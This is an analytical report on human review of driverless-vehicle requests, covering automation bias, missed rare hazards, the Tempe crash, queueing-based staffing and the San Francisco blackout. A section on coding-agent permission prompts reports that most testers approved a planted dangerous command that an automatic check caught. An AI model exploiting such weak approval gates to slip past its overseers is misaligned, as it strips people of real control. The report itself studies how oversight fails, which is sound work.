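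*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers call the first kind of mistake an error of omission and the second an error of commission. A reviewer who approves a path through a trench makes an error of commission. If the vehicle requests approval to pass a traffic cone on the left, a reviewer who studies the cone and misses a cyclist coming up behind makes an error of omission.

Mary Cummings, an engineer who has long studied how people supervise unmanned vehicles, argued in a 2004 paper on military and aviation decision aids that once people accept a computer's solution as correct, they tend to ignore contrary information or not look for it, and that urgent decisions can make this worse. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes the research on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. It also notes that automation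 bias appears in people who have only one task, so a centre can't rely on a light workload to prevent it.

Agreeing with a machine's proposal isn't always a sign of bias, because agreeing with a good planner is usually right. In a later experiment by Cummings, Andrew Clare and Christin Hart (2010), operators supervised a simulated network of unmanned vehicles, and the software prompted them at one of three rates to consider a new plan. Very frequent replanning raised their workload and made the system perform worse. But operators who ignored the prompts and kept demanding plans of their own also did worse than those who went along with the software. The experiment measured how well the mission went, so designers can't use it to estimate how many dangerous plans the cooperative operators would have refused.

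Some evidence also suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their work. Many of the studies that found bias recruited online workers, who were paid to finish quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did realistic tasks and bias still appeared, the evidence for it was much weaker.

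Remote reviewers are trained staff doing their own job, so the weaker results are probably the better guide. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts show automation bias too, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. A company therefore can't apply a figure from hospitals or cockpits to its own reviewers.

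Reviewers may be most inclined to defer to the planner when doing so is riskiest. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research by Lee and Moray, who found that people rely on automation when they trust it more than their own judgement. In the earlier fog example, a reviewer who can't see well may approve a path because the planner's judgement seems better than their own, although the planner may have requested approval because the fog limited its sensors too.

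### Long watches and the Tempe crash

Loss of vigilance is the oldest of the four findings. In 1948, Norman Mackworth published experiments in which volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more jumps as the session went on, and much of the increase came within the first half hour.

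The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is the best-known road example of failed monitoring. An Uber test vehicle was driving itself at night while an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene if necessary. The ADS detected Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator was looking at a mobile phone until about a second before the impact.

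In its 2019 report, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by the phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency. Uber could replay recordings of its operators but rarely did. It had also removed the second operator from its test vehicles, which the NTSB said made the weak oversight worse.

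The Tempe crash is strong evidence against relying on one person to watch an ADS that seldom fails. It is much weaker evidence about approving paths on request, because the vehicle never sent anyone a request. Waymo therefore has a fair reason to distinguish its agents, who answer separate requests, from the operator in Tempe. That operator's job was more like the part of Zoox's remote work that involves monitoring the fleet.

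Short requests don't remove every effect of a long shift, because a person can still become careless over a long series of them. They also don't protect against automation bias, and bad paths are just as rare.

### Missing rare errors among good paths

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools hidden among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects, much like an X-ray of a suitcase. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

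Part of the explanation is that people need stronger evidence before they report something rare. Suppose a vague shape is ten times as likely to appear in pictures with a tool as in pictures without one. If half of the pictures contain a tool, the odds that a picture with this shape contains one are 10 to 1, so the sensible answer is "yes". If only 1% do, the odds are about 1 to 10, so "no" is usually correct.

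That habit minimises the number of wrong answers, but it is a poor policy when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. In the earlier example, approving an unacceptable path cost $50,000 and mistakenly refusing a path cost $5. At those costs, a reviewer should refuse on very slight suspicion, but the rarity of bad paths encourages reviewers to approve despite it.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained screeners miss rare targets, as students do in the laboratory. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports an experiment in which breast-cancer specialists missed 30% of cancers in the normal flow of clinical cases but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common in the set. These specialists are probably a better comparison for remote reviewers than student volunteers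 are, because they were experienced and were doing their usual task.

Extremely rare targets may be even harder to spot. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Missing an item in a game has no consequences, so the exact figures may not apply to reviewing vehicle paths. But many dangerous driving situations are at least as rare, for any one reviewer, as the items players usually missed.

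How often each type of error occurs seems to matter, not only how often errors occur overall. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes an experiment in which people missed more of whichever target was rarer, even though the total number of targets stayed the same. General tiredness can't explain that difference. A reviewer who often refuses paths that are too narrow may therefore still be poor at noticing something rarer, such as a worker's raised hand.

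The evidence closest to driving comes from *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024), which reanalysed five online experiments. Licensed drivers watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each showed a hazard that required immediate action. In four of the experiments, hazards appeared in 50% of the clips in one session and 4% in the other.

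A separate group of 48 drivers had rated every clip from 0 (very safe) to 1 (very hazardous). Song and Wolfe used these ratings to calculate the rating at which participants reported a hazard half the time. The table shows how much that threshold rose when hazards became rare.

| What participants were told after each answer | Rise in the threshold |
|---|---|
| Whether it was correct | 0.30 |
| Only when they had missed a hazard | 0.23 |
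| Nothing | 0.13 |

Obvious danger reduced the effect of rarity but did not eliminate it. When participants were told whether each answer was correct, rarity raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for the least dangerous quarter of hazards and by 12 points for the most dangerous quarter. Even for the most dangerous quarter, the miss rate at least doubled when hazards were rare.

A remote reviewer has seconds rather than a third of a second, and can often watch a replay, so these miss rates are probably higher than a remote centre would see. But extra time alone doesn't solve the problem, since the breast-cancer specialists also had longer than a glance. The feedback results are harder to apply. Reviewers may hear about their decisions mainly when something has gone wrong, a situation similar to the middle row of the table. Withholding all feedback would be a bad response, because reviewers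 couldn't learn from their mistakes.

### Experiments on remote operators of vehicles

There are very few experiments on remote operators of automated vehicles. None of those described here measured the most important quantity, which is how often a trained reviewer approves a wrong manoeuvre when most proposals are right.

Most of these studies compare interfaces, as Colley and colleagues did with their simulated roadworks. In another laboratory study, 18 people helped vehicles in six driving scenarios by correcting what the vehicles had perceived, drawing their paths or setting waypoints. The researchers recorded workload, usability, preferences and eye movements. Designers can learn from both studies which screen people like, but that screen may also make it easier to approve a bad path.

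Bogg and Birrell's *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle* comes closer to measuring a mistaken decision. A person overseeing several vehicles saw a display of how likely each was to need help, with a timer for stopped vehicles and a visual alert after 10 seconds. As the title indicates, the alert reduced unnecessary interventions. Intervening unnecessarily is the opposite mistake from approving a bad path, and a display that discourages needless action could also discourage necessary action.

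The companies are best placed to provide the missing data because they have the recordings and the trained staff. Until they publish results, any figure for how often remote reviewers catch bad proposals is an estimate based on other work.

### Permission requests from AI coding agents

The largest recent comparison comes from Claude Code, a programming tool in which an AI system proposes commands and can wait for the user to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests.

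A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous. A careful user who refuses all the dangerous commands and 2% of the safe ones approves about 97% overall. A user who refuses 3% of commands at random also approves 97%, but catches only 3% of the dangerous ones. If a robotaxi company published only its approval rate, readers likewise could not tell whether its staff were reviewing paths carefully.

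Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The automatic check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and nearly all of those they refused. It let through only six of the refused commands, so using both the check and human review would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the check alone. A human reviewer who spots only faults that the vehicle's own software would catch likewise adds little, however careful they are.

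Testers also caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This matters for remote centres because remote reviews, like these permission requests, are short and separate. But each tester received only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and some of the drop may reflect differences between testers who had longer sessions and those who had shorter ones.

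The 13.6% itself is not a good estimate for remote reviewers. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, and the requests interrupted another job, whereas answering requests is a remote reviewer's job. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the data to support replacing routine approvals with its automatic check.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but people seem to engage more with a whole plan than with one step of it. If a vehicle must cross two lanes to pass roadworks, a reviewer will therefore probably think more about one request showing the entire manoeuvre than about separate requests for each lane change. The reviewer can also see where the vehicle will end up.

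### Why wider review can catch fewer errors

Adding reviews can reduce the number of errors caught if bad paths become rarer among the proposals that people see. In an illustrative example, a company first sends reviewers only its most doubtful proposals, then adds many routine ones. Reviewers mistakenly refuse 2% of the acceptable paths in both cases.

| | Selective review | Wider review |
|---|---|---|
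| Proposals reviewed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Bad paths among them | 20 | 25 |
| Share of proposals that are bad | 2% | 0.25% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 60% |
| Bad paths stopped | 18 | 15 |
| Acceptable paths refused by mistake | About 20 | About 200 |

Under the wider rule, reviewers check ten times as many proposals but stop three fewer bad paths. Because their catch rate is lower, they miss six bad paths that they would have stopped under the narrower rule. The 9,000 extra proposals contain only five bad paths, and reviewers catch three of them.

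Whether this happens depends on how far the catch rate falls. To stop as many bad paths as before, reviewers would have to catch 18 of the 25, or 72%. At 80% they would stop 20, so the wider rule would prevent more harm, but it would add a lot of staff time and delay. There are no public data on what share trained reviewers would catch, but a drop from 90% to 60% is smaller than the one in the baggage game.

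A company could give the routine proposals to different staff, so that reviewers of the doubtful ones still see bad paths fairly often. This follows from the research on rare targets, but the studies described here did not test it on remote reviewers. It would not help the staff who review the routine proposals, where only 5 paths in 9,000 are bad.

Better software has a similar effect. If an update removes half of the bad paths but the number of requests stays the same, reviewers see bad paths half as often and may catch a smaller share of those that remain. Song and Wolfe raise the same concern about road safety programmes, which make hazards rarer and may leave drivers less ready for the rest. The update is still an improvement overall, but a catch rate measured before it may no longer apply.

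### Countermeasures that researchers have tested

Warning people that they tend to miss hazards when hazards are rare does not appear to help. In one of the experiments that Song and Wolfe analysed, half of the participants learned about this low-prevalence effect beforehand, but they missed rare hazards as often as the others. A warning during training is inexpensive, but a company should not count it as a safeguard.

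*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven changes that Jeremy Wolfe's group tried making to the search task. Making people answer more slowly did not improve the detection of rare targets, and neither did having two people search together. In the double reviews proposed earlier for high-stakes questions, two reviewers who discuss the same picture may therefore both miss the fault. This is another reason to have them answer separately and look at different evidence.

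Of the changes tried, only a burst of searches with common targets and feedback on whether answers were correct improved detection in the ordinary searches that followed. People also raised more false alarms in those searches. A remote centre could begin a shift with 20 recorded requests, half of them with bad proposed paths, and show the operator the right answer after each.

Extra false alarms are a serious problem in a hospital, but they may be acceptable here. Suppose the burst raises the catch rate from 60% to 80% and mistaken refusals from 2% to 6%. At the earlier costs of $5 per mistaken refusal and $50,000 per approved bad path, the extra refusals cost about 20 cents per request, while the higher catch rate saves $25 per request if 0.25% of proposals are bad.

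Mixing test cases with known answers into ordinary work has also helped. In laboratory searches for letters, occasional test pictures with feedback reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often each target appeared in them. A centre that tests its staff only with open trenches may therefore make them better at spotting trenches but few other hazards. The test cases can also measure how well reviewers perform.

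A simpler method is to change the question people are asked. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* describes three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 adults, in which people picked out the item that looked most like a target in every picture, instead of deciding whether a target was present. This sharply reduced the low-prevalence effect and required no training. A remote centre could ask reviewers to mark the most worrying point on each path before they approve it, so that they search for danger on every request. Nobody appears to have tested this on moving traffic, but it would be easy to try.

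The best-supported remedy for automation bias is to make people decide before they see the machine's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. A reviewer could first see the street without the proposed path and answer "go", "wait" or "I cannot tell". The screen would then show the path, and the reviewer would decide again if it conflicted with their first answer. This takes longer than a single click, so it makes most sense for proposals where a mistake could injure someone.

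Explanations are less dependable. They can make people rely on the machine even more, but they help when checking its answer is easier than doing the whole task alone. For example, a reviewer can check a label saying that the path crosses a solid line by looking for the line, but nothing in the picture can confirm a label saying "94% confidence".

People miss some hazards because they press the wrong button. When Song and Wolfe's participants could correct an answer before receiving feedback, rarity had less effect on responses to the most dangerous hazards than to the least dangerous ones. An approval gate could give operators a similar chance to correct mistakes by holding each approval for a second or two and showing a large "undo" button. This delay is usually acceptable when the vehicle is stopped.

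Incentives have less effect than designers might hope. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger influence. A bonus for catching bad paths might still offset the pressure of a handling-time target, but the centre would also have to track mistaken refusals, or a reviewer could earn the bonus by refusing everything.

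## How many reviewers a fleet needs

Asking reviewers to mark the most worrying point on a path, or to judge the street before they see the proposal, makes each review longer. A remote centre needs enough reviewers to cover that time. The number depends on how often vehicles request a review, how long each review takes, and how long a vehicle can reasonably wait for a reviewer.

### Load per vehicle

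Staffing calculations start from the offered load, which is the average number of reviewers that the requests keep busy:

load = vehicles × requests per vehicle-hour × handling time in hours

Handling time runs from when a reviewer opens a request until they are free for the next one. It includes the time they spend writing notes and, in some designs, watching the manoeuvre. The fleet count includes only vehicles in service during the busiest hour, since a parked vehicle rarely needs help with its path.

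If each vehicle sends 4 requests an hour and each request takes 45 seconds to review, each vehicle creates three minutes of work an hour, or 5% of a reviewer's time. A hundred vehicles create enough work to occupy five reviewers continuously.

Five reviewers would not be enough for a fleet whose requests would occupy five reviewers on average. Requests arrive irregularly, so eight vehicles may need help at one moment and two at another, and reviewers can't use idle time to answer requests that haven't arrived yet. If there are only enough reviewers to match the average load, the queue tends to keep growing.

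### Erlang C and the square-root rule

Call centres often estimate waiting with the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang, who studied telephone traffic. It assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most take a short time and a few take much longer, and that each one waits in a single queue until a reviewer is free. With a load of *A* and *n* reviewers:

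P(wait) = W / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)! + W)

W = (Aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − A)

The terms before W in the denominator are the relative chances that 0, 1, 2, ..., *n* − 1 requests are open, which leaves at least one reviewer free. W is the relative chance that all the reviewers are busy. With a load of 5 and 8 reviewers, W is 25.8 and the other terms add up to 128.6, so the chance of waiting is 25.8 / 154.4, or about 17%.

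Vehicles that have to wait spend an average of h / (n − A) in the queue, where *h* is the handling time. Here that is 45 / 3, or 15 seconds.

The square-root rule is a shortcut for choosing *n*. If a reviewer were always free, the number of open requests would vary around *A* with a standard deviation of √A. The rule adds a multiple of that figure as a safety margin:

n = A + β√A

The table uses β = 1 and rounds up.

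| Vehicles in service | Load | Reviewers | Vehicles per reviewer | Time reviewers are busy | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 8 | 12.5 | 63% | 17% | 15 s |
| 1,000 | 50 | 58 | 17 | 86% | 19% | 6 s |
| 3,000 | 150 | 163 | 18 | 92% | 21% | 3.5 s |

As the fleet grows, the share of requests that wait approaches 22%, but the waits get shorter. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, gives a typical call-centre target of answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds. Even the smallest centre in the table would start about 96% of its reviews within that time.

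A large centre needs few extra reviewers to meet a stricter standard. Setting β to 2 cuts the share of requests that wait to about 3%, and for 3,000 vehicles this requires 175 reviewers instead of 163.

### Where pooling stops helping

Growing a fleet from 100 vehicles to 1,000 raises the number of vehicles each reviewer can handle from 12.5 to 17. Tripling it to 3,000 adds only about one more. The number cannot exceed 20, because each vehicle needs three minutes of attention per hour.

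Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate the fan-out. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, measures a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, or how long it can work without attention. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, relates fan-out to how long a robot stays active after an instruction and how long the person spends instructing it. Fan-out is commonly calculated as the first time divided by the second. If a vehicle requests help every 15 minutes and each request takes 45 seconds to handle, the fan-out is 900 / 45, or 20. This is an upper limit, not a recommended staffing level, because it leaves no margin for two vehicles that request help at once.

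To get past the ceiling, a company has to make requests rarer or shorter. If each vehicle sent two requests an hour instead of four, 84 reviewers could support 3,000 vehicles, or about 36 each. Fewer requests are an improvement if the planner now handles more scenes correctly. But a company could get the same staffing figures by raising the threshold for sending a request, so that vehicles drive doubtful paths without review.

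Pooling also requires that any reviewer can take any request. Ten cities that each run a separate centre for 100 vehicles need 80 reviewers in total, while one shared centre needs 58. Waymo lets agents handle only the request types they are certified for, which similarly splits one large pool into smaller, overlapping ones. The rule is sensible, but a centre should certify most of its staff for common requests, so that only rare and difficult ones depend on a few people.

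### Approving every manoeuvre

Requiring approval for every manoeuvre would take a much larger workforce. Suppose a vehicle in city traffic turns, changes lane or passes an obstruction once a minute. At 45 seconds per review, each vehicle would occupy a reviewer 75% of the time, and 3,000 vehicles would need 2,298 reviewers, or one for every 1.3 vehicles. The company would save very little compared with putting a driver in each car.

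The idea would be impractical even with faster reviews. If each review took 10 seconds, the fleet would still need 523 reviewers, more than one for every six vehicles. Even if a reviewer were always free, each vehicle would spend 10 seconds of every minute waiting for an answer. Nearly all of these manoeuvres would be acceptable, so the low-prevalence effect on reviewers would be at its strongest.

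### People on duty and people employed

The staffing formulas give the number of people on duty at once, but a company has to employ several people to keep one desk staffed day and night. According to Interiano, Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four days on with three off and three days on with four off. They average 42 hours a week, so covering all 168 hours of the week at one desk takes four people, before allowing for holidays, illness and training.

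Breaks raise the number further. May Mobility's letter describes a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus half an hour for lunch. An agent on shift from 9:45 a.m. to 6 p.m. therefore works 6 hours and 55 minutes, or 84% of the shift. With that schedule, a centre that needs 58 people answering requests must have about 70 on shift.

A company can't correct a shortage of agents quickly. Motional's training takes about 60 days, so the company would have to start preparing new agents about two months before a planned expansion.

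### What Waymo's figures allow

All seven companies refused to give Senator Edward J. Markey's office their request rates, but a company's staffing limits how many requests it can answer. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time and 3,000 vehicles, which drove over 4 million miles a week.

Waymo has not published its average handling time or how busy its agents are. Assume that an answer takes 30 seconds and that agents are busy 70% of the time:

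answers per hour = 70 × 0.7 × 3,600 / 30 = 5,880

answers per week = 5,880 × 168 ≈ 988,000

miles per answer = 4,000,000 / 988,000 ≈ 4

On these assumptions, Waymo's agents could answer at most about one request per 4 miles, or roughly 2.5 per passenger ride. If an answer takes 15 seconds, the limit is one per 2 miles, and if it takes a minute, one per 8 miles.

This is an upper limit, and the agents may answer far fewer requests. The 70 agents include the team that responds to collisions and arranges towing, and others spend time checking whether a car is clean. If Waymo's vehicles drive twice the average mileage in the busiest hour and the number of agents stays at 70, the agents can answer only one request per 8 miles during that hour. In its letter, Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

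Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 agents gives about 43 vehicles each. The agents answer requests rather than watch the cars, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes them as "overseeing" the fleet. Some of the cars will also be charging or parked. If agents are busy 70% of the time, there is about one minute of an agent's attention per vehicle per hour, compared with three minutes in the worked example.

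### Requests that lapse before an answer

Waymo says its ADS resolves most requests before an agent answers, so vehicles may send many more requests than agents answer. If four in five requests are resolved before an agent opens them, those requests take up no staff time, and the same 70 agents could support one request every 0.8 miles.

Some requests will lapse while an agent is studying the scene. If an agent spends 10 seconds on each lapsed request and 30 on each answered one, the average is 14 seconds, and the limit becomes one request every 1.9 miles. A published rate of requests per mile would therefore be of little use without the share of requests that lapse and the time agents spend on them.

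The share of requests that lapse also depends on how quickly the agents work. Suppose the ADS resolves half of its open questions every 10 seconds. If agents reply after 5 seconds, about 29% of requests lapse first, and if they reply after 20 seconds, 75% do. If a centre became slower, its vehicles would appear more capable even though their software had not changed. Companies should therefore report lapsed requests alongside answering times.

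Erlang C overestimates the queue for optional questions because it assumes that every vehicle waits for an answer. The related Erlang B formula assumes that a request is dropped immediately if all the reviewers are busy. Optional questions fall somewhere between these assumptions, since some wait for a while and then lapse. Erlang C is the better guide for an approval gate, because a stopped vehicle usually keeps waiting. A centre should calculate staffing for its approval gates separately, or the lapsed requests will make its average workload look lighter than it is.

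### Ratios at other companies

Cruise published more about its remote staff than Waymo has, though its figures are no longer current. In November 2023, shortly after the company suspended its driverless service, chief executive Kyle Vogt wrote that remote staff assisted its robotaxis for 2–4% of driving time. He added that the vehicles resolved many requests themselves before a person looked, and Waymo now says much the same of its own vehicles. Cruise told CNBC that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles.

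These figures are consistent, since a load of 0.02 to 0.04 per vehicle across 15 to 20 vehicles would keep an assistant busy 30% to 80% of the time. The New York Times had reported a much larger figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle, but that counted Cruise's wider operations staff. Comparing companies requires checking which employees each ratio includes.

Chinese operators have also given ratios, mostly to investors. Pony.ai, which runs robotaxis in several Chinese cities, said in 2025 that it was aiming for one remote assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of that year. If assistants were busy 70% of the time, that target would allow 84 seconds of help per vehicle-hour.

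Remote driving supports far fewer vehicles per person. In one scenario in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), 125 remote drivers do the work of 250 truck drivers, or two trucks each. This is possible because remote drivers switch to another truck between trips, but a moving truck still occupies one person completely.

A fleet can have a high ratio of vehicles to reviewers because the planner rarely needs help, because the reviewers hurry, or because the vehicles fail to request review when they should. The ratio by itself is therefore not evidence of safety.

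### Published staffing models

Several researchers have used queueing formulas to estimate that driverless fleets need very few remote staff. In *Beyond safety drivers*, Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) assumed that driverless vehicles make up a tenth of U.S. traffic and need 10 minutes of help once every 11,000 miles. They concluded that one remote driver could replace 14,840 human drivers.

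That comparison counts ordinary motorists who each drive about 13,500 miles a year, so it doesn't mean that one person could support 14,840 robotaxis in service. It is also hard to reconcile with the city results. Hampshire and colleagues estimate that the New York area, where people drive 93.5 billion miles a year, would need 103 remote drivers. If a tenth of those miles are driverless, each remote driver covers about 91 million, less than half of the 200 million implied by the 14,840 figure.

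Goodall used Erlang C to estimate how many operators would be needed if every vehicle in the United States drove itself, with about 25 million on the road at the busiest time. The table shows some of his estimates, which account for night shifts and days off.

| Average time between requests, per vehicle | Operators at 1 minute per request | Operators at 10 minutes per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 million | 14.4 million |
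| 10 hours | 147,000 | 1.4 million |
| 397 hours | 4,074 | 37,538 |

The request rate and the handling time account for nearly all of the variation in how many reviewers a fleet needs. Goodall found that tightening the target failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion required only 6.3% more operators when requests came every 397 hours and took five minutes each. Very large pools can meet strict targets with few extra operators, provided that requests are independent and no shared cause makes many vehicles send them at once.

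The request rate is the weak point in both models. Goodall's 397 hours and the 11,000 miles in Hampshire and colleagues' model come from California's disengagement reports, which record when a test vehicle's automation switched off or its safety driver took over. Goodall warns that a disengagement isn't the same as a request for help and that future vehicles may request help more often.

Waymo's staffing suggests that the difference is very large. At one request per 11,000 miles, its fleet would send about 364 requests a week, or two an hour. Even if each request took 10 minutes, the work would occupy an average of only 0.36 of an agent. Waymo's agents have other duties, but it seems unlikely that a company would keep 70 people on duty for so little work. At three minutes of help per vehicle-hour, as in this section's worked example, Goodall's national total would be about 4.3 million operators,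 close to the 4.4 million people he reports were working as drivers in the United States.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) considers a system in which one vehicle's request goes to many people at once. Software simulates several ways the scene might develop, and a different person answers each version before the vehicle gets there. In this design, the number of staff grows more slowly than the number of requests. Drivers in the Los Angeles area cover about 2.1 times as many miles as those around Minneapolis, but the model gives Los Angeles only 1.8 times as many operators. In the ten metropolitan areas modelled, operators were busy 65% to 87% of the time.

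Assigning more people to each request does not reduce the staff needed per task in the same way. Daw and colleagues found that doubling the number of tasks in each batch exactly doubles the staff needed when batches are large. They also warn that a centre will have too few people if it treats each batch as a series of separate requests. This applies to double reviews of high-stakes questions, because both reviewers must be free at about the same time. If every request from 1,000 vehicles needed two reviewers, the load would double to 100, and the square-root rule's figure of 110 people would be too few for the same level of service.

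These models also use a fixed request rate, although vehicles that learn from their reviewers' answers should need less help over time. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), from the University of California, Berkeley, covers fleets of robots that learn while a limited number of people supervise them. A remote centre should recalculate its load after each major software update, using the requests it actually received.

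### How a busy centre shortens reviews

The large centres in the worked example look efficient because their reviewers are rarely idle, but this leaves almost no spare time for slower, more careful reviews. The next table shows the effect of increasing the average review time from 45 to 52 seconds with the same number of reviewers.

| Vehicles in service | Reviewers | New load | Average wait for requests that queue |
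|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 5.8 | 23 s |
| 1,000 | 58 | 57.8 | About 4 minutes |
| 3,000 | 163 | 173 | Grows without limit |

With 3,000 vehicles, the queue can't clear if the average review takes more than 49 seconds. A reviewer who watches a replay or checks another camera delays the vehicles still waiting, and a supervisor who sees the queue growing will probably press reviewers to answer faster. If they cut the average to 35 seconds, the load falls from 150 to 117 and the waits almost disappear. The centre's usual performance figures improve, but they don't measure whether reviewers are missing more bad paths.

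The staff savings are small compared with the possible harm. Cutting reviews from 45 to 30 seconds would let the 3,000-vehicle centre employ 110 reviewers at a time instead of 163. If each reviewer costs $30 an hour, the company saves $1,590 an hour. The fleet sends 12,000 requests an hour. If 1 in 10,000 proposals is bad and each one that reviewers miss costs $50,000, as in the earlier examples, a fall of about 2.7 percentage points in the catch rate would cancel the saving.

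It is uncertain how far the catch rate would fall. Hampshire and colleagues cite research in which people under stress considered fewer alternatives, which would be a serious problem in a reviewer deciding whether to approve a path or wait. But in the experiments on rare targets described earlier, making people answer more slowly did not help them find more targets. Extra seconds are probably most useful when the reviewer has something specific to do with them, such as watching the replay.

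A centre should therefore limit how busy its reviewers are, as well as how long vehicles wait. Keeping reviewers busy no more than 80% of the time would take 188 of them for the 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 16. The average review could then rise to 56 seconds before the queue became unstable. If the centre can't find enough staff, it can run fewer vehicles. Zoox says in its letter that it tracks how busy its tacticians are in real time and, when necessary, will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more tacticians or move sessions to another centre. Taking vehicles out of service means lost fares, but it reduces the load without rushing reviewers.

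## When many vehicles ask at once

Zoox can shrink its fleet when its tacticians get too busy, but that only works if the queue grows slowly enough for the company to react. A power cut that disables hundreds of traffic lights can make many vehicles request help within minutes. Because these requests share a cause, they violate the staffing formulas' assumption that requests are independent.

### Why a larger pool stops helping

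When requests are independent, quiet vehicles partly offset busy ones, so a large centre needs only a small margin of spare reviewers. Suppose *N* vehicles each have a chance *q* of having a request open at a given moment, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always ask together). The standard deviation of the number of open requests is:

√(N·q·(1 − q)·(1 + (N − 1)·ρ))

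The table uses q = 5%, which matches the earlier example of three minutes of help per vehicle-hour.

| Vehicles | Average load | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6.9 | 22.8 |
| 3,000 | 150 | 11.9 | 66.5 |

A correlation of 0.01 between cars' requests is too small to notice when comparing two cars, but it more than triples the standard deviation of the load from a fleet of 1,000. Tripling the fleet only lowers the standard deviation from 46% of the load to 44%. Past averages can also hide the problem, because the correlation may be close to zero for months and then very high for one evening.

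### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm it was safe to go. In its filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says the vehicles wait until an agent handles such a request. The confirmation was therefore an approval gate, although Waymo told Senator Markey that its automated driving system keeps driving while a request is open.

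The city gave its account two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covers the police, fire and emergency management departments. The filings together give this timeline.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About noon | Some signal outages detected; few problems for Waymo's vehicles at first | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic | SFMTA |
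| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo vehicle; it arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a vehicle blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
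| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and after over 96% of these the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. According to a hearing summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve vehicles in at least 63 instances. The summary also describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and one vehicle could stop several times.

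Waymo says that some of the 1,593 stops had causes such as congestion or erratic drivers, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the vehicle needed help. The total therefore doesn't measure how often reviewers were late. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but it doesn't say how many of those crossings required a confirmation, so the figure can't show how well the gate worked.

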